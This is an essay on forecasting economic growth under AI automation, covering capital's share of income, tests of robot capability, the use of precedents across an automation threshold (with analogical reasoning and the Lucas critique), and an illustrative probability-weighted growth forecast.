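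Still, we can tell without good data that growth accelerated at some point. If population had always grown at its late 18th-century rate of about 0.45 percent a year, reaching 720 million in 1750, only one person would have been alive in about 2800 BC. When and why growth accelerated is uncertain.

Growth may not have accelerated smoothly. It could have been roughly constant within each era and jumped when farming and later industry arrived. It would then be hard to say whether AI would cause another jump, since two jumps are very little evidence. Better institutions could also explain why growth sped up. If inventors became more likely to keep what they earned, innovation could have increased along with population without population causing it. Kremer accepts that institutions affect how inventive people are, but expects a larger population to produce more ideas in the long run as long as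 the quality of institutions doesn't depend on population.

In one test, Kremer compares societies that had no possible technological contact instead of relying on a single world trend. Those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence than the world trend that population itself mattered, though few societies were isolated long enough to include.

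### What would separate the futures early

Since the three futures end with capital receiving 0, 36 or 100 percent of income, capital's share looks like an obvious early warning. Jones and Tonetti's formulas make it possible to calculate that share at each stage of automation. The table assumes that their full-automation curve adds the same constant that the curve with permanent human tasks subtracts. (The paper's list of fitted constants appears to reverse two of them. The order used here reproduces its long-run share of 36 percent.)

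| Share automated (*a*) | Permanent human tasks | Vanishing human share | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 90% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 95% | 35% | 36% | 38% |
| 97% | 0% | 36% | 44% |

Capital's share would help distinguish between possible futures only late in automation. Even when machines do 95 percent of tasks, which would take almost 80 years at the historical pace, the share differs by only 3 percentage points between the most different futures. The fitted curve's error is larger than that, since it misses the actual 2023 share of 42 percent by 5 points. Capital's share also rose by 9 points between 2000 and 2023, so a further rise of a few points would not clearly indicate any one of these futures.

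The record of partial automation could be misleading. In Lashkari and colleagues' model of computer vision, AI spreads to 23 percent of firms by 2035, and labor's share of income first falls and then recovers. Someone who saw only the fall would wrongly conclude that people were becoming unnecessary.

The pace of automation doesn't reliably distinguish these futures either. Suppose that 95 percent of tasks are automated and that machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year if the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Other things equal, the rate would be about 1.5 percent if some tasks stay human permanently and 1.9 percent if all tasks are eventually automated. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the historical pace could plausibly be off by a factor of two, which is too imprecise to detect such small differences.

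Researchers disagree about how much automation has increased recently. *No Recent Automation Revolution*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about an earlier attempt to measure job automation, reports no net change in the overall level over two decades, whereas Jones and Tonetti's automated share rose by 9 percentage points between 2000 and 2023. The post cautions that people may describe a job as "highly automated" relative to what they are used to, which would hide a gradual increase. It also finds no correlation between a job becoming more automated and changes in its pay or employment, so pay and employment are poor substitutes for measuring automation directly.

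A better approach is to test machines on the hardest tasks before it makes economic sense to use them. The three futures differ in whether machines can do the last tasks, and researchers can test that in a laboratory long before firms adopt the machines. Suppose a robot could rewire a renovated building without help, but only at a hundred times an electrician's cost. It would have no effect on capital's share of income, growth or the measured pace of automation. But it would show that the task can technically be automated, even if people keep doing it for other reasons. If robots kept failing at such tasks for decades despite large budgets, it would become more likely that some tasks will always be done by humans.

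Bayesian Investor cites recent robots that learned dexterous movements as a sign that better software is overcoming the limits of robot hardware. But dexterity is only part of an electrician's job, and the relevant test is whether a robot can complete a whole task in an unfamiliar building. No finite set of tests could rule out a task that machines can't do. But each success would reduce the amount of work that could plausibly still require humans, and how much of that work is likely to remain determines how high output could go.

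Economists could also track how much human work goes into building another machine, counting everyone from miners to maintenance crews. If that amount fell quickly in the industries that make chips, robots and power plants, reinvestment could speed up while restaurants and schools still seemed unchanged. National growth statistics would show the change only once those industries became a large part of the economy.

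## Using precedents on one side of a threshold and not on the other

Steady growth under partial automation is consistent with several very different futures, so a forecaster can't determine from the record alone which precedents also apply to full automation. Engineers, judges and economists sometimes apply a precedent only up to some threshold, and do so for good reasons. The practice can also look like choosing evidence to suit a conclusion, and sometimes it is.

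### Why mechanism matters more than resemblance

An argument from precedent is a kind of argument from analogy. It starts with two cases that are alike in some respects, notes a further feature of the first, and concludes that the second has that feature too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why counting similarities is a poor way to judge such arguments. For example, having the same color is logically very similar to having the same length, because in both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that lines of the same length do.

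The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. The features the two cases share must be causally related to the feature one wants to infer, and the cases must not differ in anything essential to that relation. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid, which helped them develop the theory of heat conduction. But the theory of fluid flow depends on the fluid being conserved, and heat turned out not to be conserved, so the analogy failed Hesse's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this test too strict, because what counts as essential depends on what one wants to infer.

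Paul Bartha's version of the test avoids this problem. To apply it, we state explicitly why the result holds in the first case, list the features that this explanation relies on, and check whether the second case lacks any of them. According to the models with weak links, growth stayed near 2 percent because output needed people for some tasks and reinvestment could not supply more people. This explanation relies on there being some task that still needs people. An economy that is 99 percent automated has such a task, but an economy with full automation of goods doesn't, so the precedent applies only to the 99 percent automated economy.

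Growth may instead have stayed steady because each great invention arrived in time to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, whether the precedent still applies depends on that difficulty, which automating research wouldn't necessarily remove. People who agree on the data may therefore disagree about whether a precedent still applies because they explain the data differently.

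Under Bartha's test, the case that looks less similar can also make the stronger analogy. The discovery of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes gives some reason to think that Mars could support life. Present-day Mars is colder than ancient Mars was, and so more like Antarctica, but the discovery is better evidence for life on ancient Mars because cold hinders life. Likewise, computers resemble AI much more than ancient farmers do, but the farming economy may be a better guide to what happens when machines can produce more machines, because its extra output led to more workers.

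An analogy can be good even if nobody knows the mechanism behind it. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and suggested that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. Someone could similarly argue that 2 percent growth has persisted through so many changes that it would probably persist through full automation. That argument deserves some weight, but Franklin treated the resemblance as a reason to run an experiment, and nobody can yet run one on a fully automated economy.

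In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton argues that no general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. Each good analogy depends on a particular fact that holds in both cases, which people have to establish by investigation. Bartha (2020) summarizes the idea in *Norton's material theory of analogy* by saying that this local fact "powers" the inference.

One of Norton's examples is a pattern that engineers use on only one side of a boundary. When hot gas flows through a tube, friction with the wall slows it down, and the wall also takes heat from it. Friction is easy to measure from the drop in pressure, while heat transfer is much harder to measure. The Reynolds analogy, named after the engineer Osborne Reynolds, relates standard measures of the two:

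heat transfer = friction / 8

The formula works roughly in turbulent flow, where eddies move gas between the center of the tube and the wall, carrying both momentum and heat. It fails in slow, smooth flow, which has no eddies.

An engineer can justify using the formula only for turbulent gas. Eddies explain why it works there, dye or smoke in the tube shows whether they are present, and engineers have tested the formula on both sides of the boundary between smooth and turbulent flow. Economists have a similar explanation for steady growth, but they have no measurements from a fully automated economy.

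The same analogy can also be good for one conclusion and bad for another. Physicists in the 1930s modeled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. The model was good at predicting when a large nucleus would split but poor at predicting the energy levels of nuclei. In economics, Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. On the farm with two tasks, ten times as much tilling less than doubled output, but a tenth as much would cut output by 82 percent. A long record of slow gains from automation is therefore weak evidence that harm from AI would also be slow.

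### A pattern that fails when its cause changes

A well-known example from economics is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The large forecasting models of the 1970s implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) explained why this need not follow, an argument now called the Lucas critique.

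In one of Lucas's models, sellers see the price of their own product before they know how prices are changing elsewhere. When all prices rise unexpectedly, many sellers mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for their product, and they produce more. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent, and people expect inflation of 2 percent. In years with 4 percent inflation, output is 1 percent above trend. An economist who sees this reliable pattern in the data may suggest raising inflation to 6 percent permanently, to keep output 2 percent above trend. But people would soon expect 6 percent, and output would return to its trend.

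Accurate forecasts in the past would not have revealed the problem. Lucas observed that forecasters kept adjusting their equations after recent errors, which made them good at predicting the next few quarters, but this success was not evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. Forecasts of about 2 percent growth have also done well over long periods, but the economy needed human labor throughout.

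Lucas also offered an alternative, which was to model why people behave as they do and use that model to predict how they will behave when conditions change. He applied this to a tax credit that encourages firms to buy equipment. An earlier estimate had treated the credit as permanent, but firms have more reason to hurry if they expect it to end. Lucas calculated that if the credit typically lasted one year and then disappeared for five, its introduction would increase investment about 4.5 times as much as the earlier estimate implied, though he expected a more realistic model to give a somewhat smaller figure.

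Full automation differs from Lucas's examples in two ways. The patterns he described fail because people change their expectations, whereas full automation would stop scarce labor from limiting output whether or not anyone expected it. His model was also easier to test than a model of full automation. It implied that the link between inflation and output would be weaker where the general price level was less predictable, which economists could check with existing data. Even so, Keynesian economists questioned how much of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s his critique explained.

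### Which precedents lose their force

The table sorts the main precedents by mechanism. The last column assumes that machines do every task in producing both goods and ideas.

| Precedent | Likely mechanism | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stayed near 2 percent through electricity and computers | People did essential tasks, and reinvestment couldn't supply more people | Loses its force |
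| Wages rose as machines improved | Machines made the remaining human work more valuable | Loses its force, probably before the last task |
| Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy | Firms had to replace equipment, reorganize and retrain staff | Keeps part of its force |
| Elevator operators kept their jobs for decades after automatic elevators appeared | Passengers were uneasy without an operator | Still applies where customers or laws insist on a person |
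| Research needed ever more effort, from agriculture to semiconductors | People found the easier ideas first | Still applies, but may not stop growth from accelerating |

If machines did all AI research but people still produced most goods, the first two precedents would still apply to the wider economy. The main question would then be whether AI progress could accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues point out that electricity, capital or slow growth in the wider economy could limit the supply of computing power, and that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow deployment. These limits could apply even if machines did all the research.

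Only some of the causes of slow adoption in the past would still apply under full automation. Past firms had to train employees to use new machines. A firm without employees wouldn't have to do that, but it would still have to wait for equipment and buildings. Self-driving cars are harder to classify because some of the delay came from technical problems, which would end once machines could drive safely everywhere, and some came from rules and public caution, which would remain.

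Construction time can greatly affect growth even if no people work on the site. Suppose a group of automated factories can build a copy of itself in two years. Output then doubles every two years, growing 41 percent a year. If each new group also has to wait eight years for permits and a power connection, and nobody can apply until the previous group is running, doubling takes ten years and growth is 7 percent. But if the owners can apply eight years ahead, the wait only postpones the start of fast growth. A forecaster who relies on past delays therefore has to consider whether those delays could overlap.

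### Objections to dividing the precedents

Critics can say that the threshold lets believers in explosive growth dismiss any counterexample. Whenever automation fails to produce such growth, believers can point to a task that people still do and say that automation was not yet full.

Courts face a similar problem when they limit a precedent. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle containing a dead snail. The judgment applied to products that customers had no chance to inspect. Judges later extended it to a case where a company's bad repairs caused a lift to collapse, but not to one where a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of the defect. This exception was not arbitrary, since the original judgment already contained the condition.

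The condition for full automation also predates the current debate, since Aghion and colleagues derived it years before companies had AI systems that could do much office work. Economists can also test the excuse that people still did some task, because a task that holds back output takes up a large share of costs. On the farm with ten times as much tilling, harvesting accounts for 91 percent of costs. If the leftover human work in some industry made up only 2 percent of costs, then at σ = 0.5 even infinitely fast workers would raise output by just 2 percent. That work could not be what was holding the industry back, so the believer would need another explanation.

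Forecasters can assign a probability to full automation without knowing its date, even if, as another objection holds, nobody can see the threshold coming. They shouldn't expect growth statistics to provide a warning, and anyone who waits for growth to change won't have much time to prepare. But some evidence about the probability is available in advance. The finding by Li and colleagues that partial automation is often cheapest favors a later threshold. In *Data-Driven Automation*, how far automation goes in the long run depends on how easily tasks can replace one another and how quickly extra data become less useful, and economists can study both before automation is complete.

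We can define full automation of goods without a list of all tasks, which would keep changing as people create new ones. It means that, with the same technology and enough land and materials, doubling the number of machines could double output without any more human work. The economy in the earlier example is still far from that condition. When machines do half of the tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 units of capital produce 364 units of output, and doubling the capital raises output by only 5 percent.

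If output came to depend on new tasks that only people could do, the economy would move back below the threshold, and the old precedents would apply again. But machines might soon learn the new tasks, since data from one task can also make them better at another, as *Data-Driven Automation* assumes.

The most serious problem is that nobody has tested the models beyond the threshold. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models how to tax the profits from automation, extends the Lucas critique to models of this kind. AI might change what a firm is and how it creates value, but the models' parameters come from the world before that change. The paper therefore describes its results as "disciplined conditional reasoning rather than prediction".

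The growth models can be very sensitive to such changes. In the private business version of Jones and Tonetti's model, the index of increasing returns is 0.95, just below the level at which growth explodes. If AI weakened diminishing returns to research, as Coey thinks it might, and β fell from 3 to 2.8, the index would rise to about 1.02.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* separates results that depend only on whether a mechanism exists and which direction it works in from those that depend on its size. By that standard, the most reliable conclusion is that scarce labor no longer limits output under full automation, which is true for every value of σ below one. Growth of 20 or 30 percent is a less reliable conclusion because it depends on saving rates, the cost of machines and other quantities that could change. A forecast of 2 percent growth under full automation is also untested,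 and it lacks a model of what would keep growth at that rate.

If growth can start to accelerate while people still do some tasks, then precedents are also unsafe to rely on below 100 percent automation. This objection is correct, so the share of tasks automated can't be the only boundary. The Reynolds analogy also has more than one boundary, since it fails for liquids even when the flow is turbulent.

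The record of steady growth comes from an economy in which people did essential tasks, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and feedback was below one. If machines took over 5 percent of the remaining tasks in a year, that year would fall outside the record, even if people still did half of all tasks. Growth might stay normal that year, but past automation would be weak evidence that it would.

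### Conditions for a principled division

The objections suggest that anyone who sets a precedent aside should first name the variable and the value at which the precedent stops applying, before seeing how the forecast turns out. The same model should explain the results on both sides of the threshold, including at least one that it could have got wrong. Anyone making this argument should also give up every other precedent that depends on the missing mechanism, including those that support their own position.

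Cunningham and colleagues calculate a threshold of 15 percent per index point for AI research. This threshold meets the first condition well, because later data could show that it was wrong. Someone who says only that AI is more general than earlier technologies has given no value to check.

Jones and Tonetti's model only partly meets the second condition. It covers both sides of the threshold, but its success with the 20th century is little evidence of which of its three futures is right.

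People who expect full automation to break the old pattern should be careful with precedents from the rapid progress in computing. Those gains happened while people still did the remaining work, so a forecaster can't project them beyond the threshold without explaining why they would continue. Likewise, anyone who applies the precedent of steady 2 percent growth to a fully automated economy should say which limit would replace scarce labor.

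### An illustrative forecast

A forecast can treat the two sides of the threshold differently by giving each its own growth rate and probability. Suppose someone wants to predict annual growth in 2045. The invented figures below show the calculation for three situations, using two sets of probabilities.

| Situation in the chosen year | Annual growth | Probability A | Contribution to mean A | Probability B | Contribution to mean B |
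|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial automation | 2.5% | 80% | 2.0 points | 95% | 2.4 points |
| Full automation, with construction time, rules or slow adoption still limiting growth | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points | 2.5% | 0.1 points |
| Explosive growth, which has reached 20 percent by then | 20% | 10% | 2.0 points | 2.5% | 0.5 points |
| Mean growth | | | 4.5% | | 3.0% |

Both forecasts have a median and most likely growth rate of 2.5 percent, because partial automation has more than half of the probability in each, but their means differ by 1.5 points. A mean of 4.5 percent is an average over three situations, none of which has that growth rate, so it is not a prediction that growth will be 4.5 percent.

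Past automation is most useful for estimating the growth rate in the first row. Even a fairly large correction to that rate would have a modest effect, since lowering it from 2.5 to 2 percent would reduce the mean in forecast A from 4.5 to 4.1 percent. Moving another 10 points of probability from partial automation to explosive growth would raise the mean to 6.25 percent, but the record of steady growth is almost no evidence for or against that move.

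Precedents about construction, regulation and adoption help a forecaster choose between the second and third rows. If the forecaster used them to move half of the 10 percent probability of explosive growth into the second row, the mean in forecast A would fall to 3.75 percent. Precedents can't establish the 20 percent growth rate in the third row, which has to come from a model. If the model gave 30 percent instead, and the probability stayed at 10 percent, the mean would be 5.5 percent.

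The unlikely situations matter even more over a long period. If each of the three growth rates lasted 20 years, output would rise 1.6-fold in the first case, 2.7-fold in the second and 38-fold in the third. With the probabilities in forecast A, the average increase is 5.4-fold, and explosive growth accounts for about 70 percent of that average. Compounding the mean growth rate of 4.5 percent would give only a 2.4-fold increase. The median increase is 1.6-fold, so a pension fund planning for the most likely case and a government preparing for rapid change could use the same forecast and reach very different decisions.
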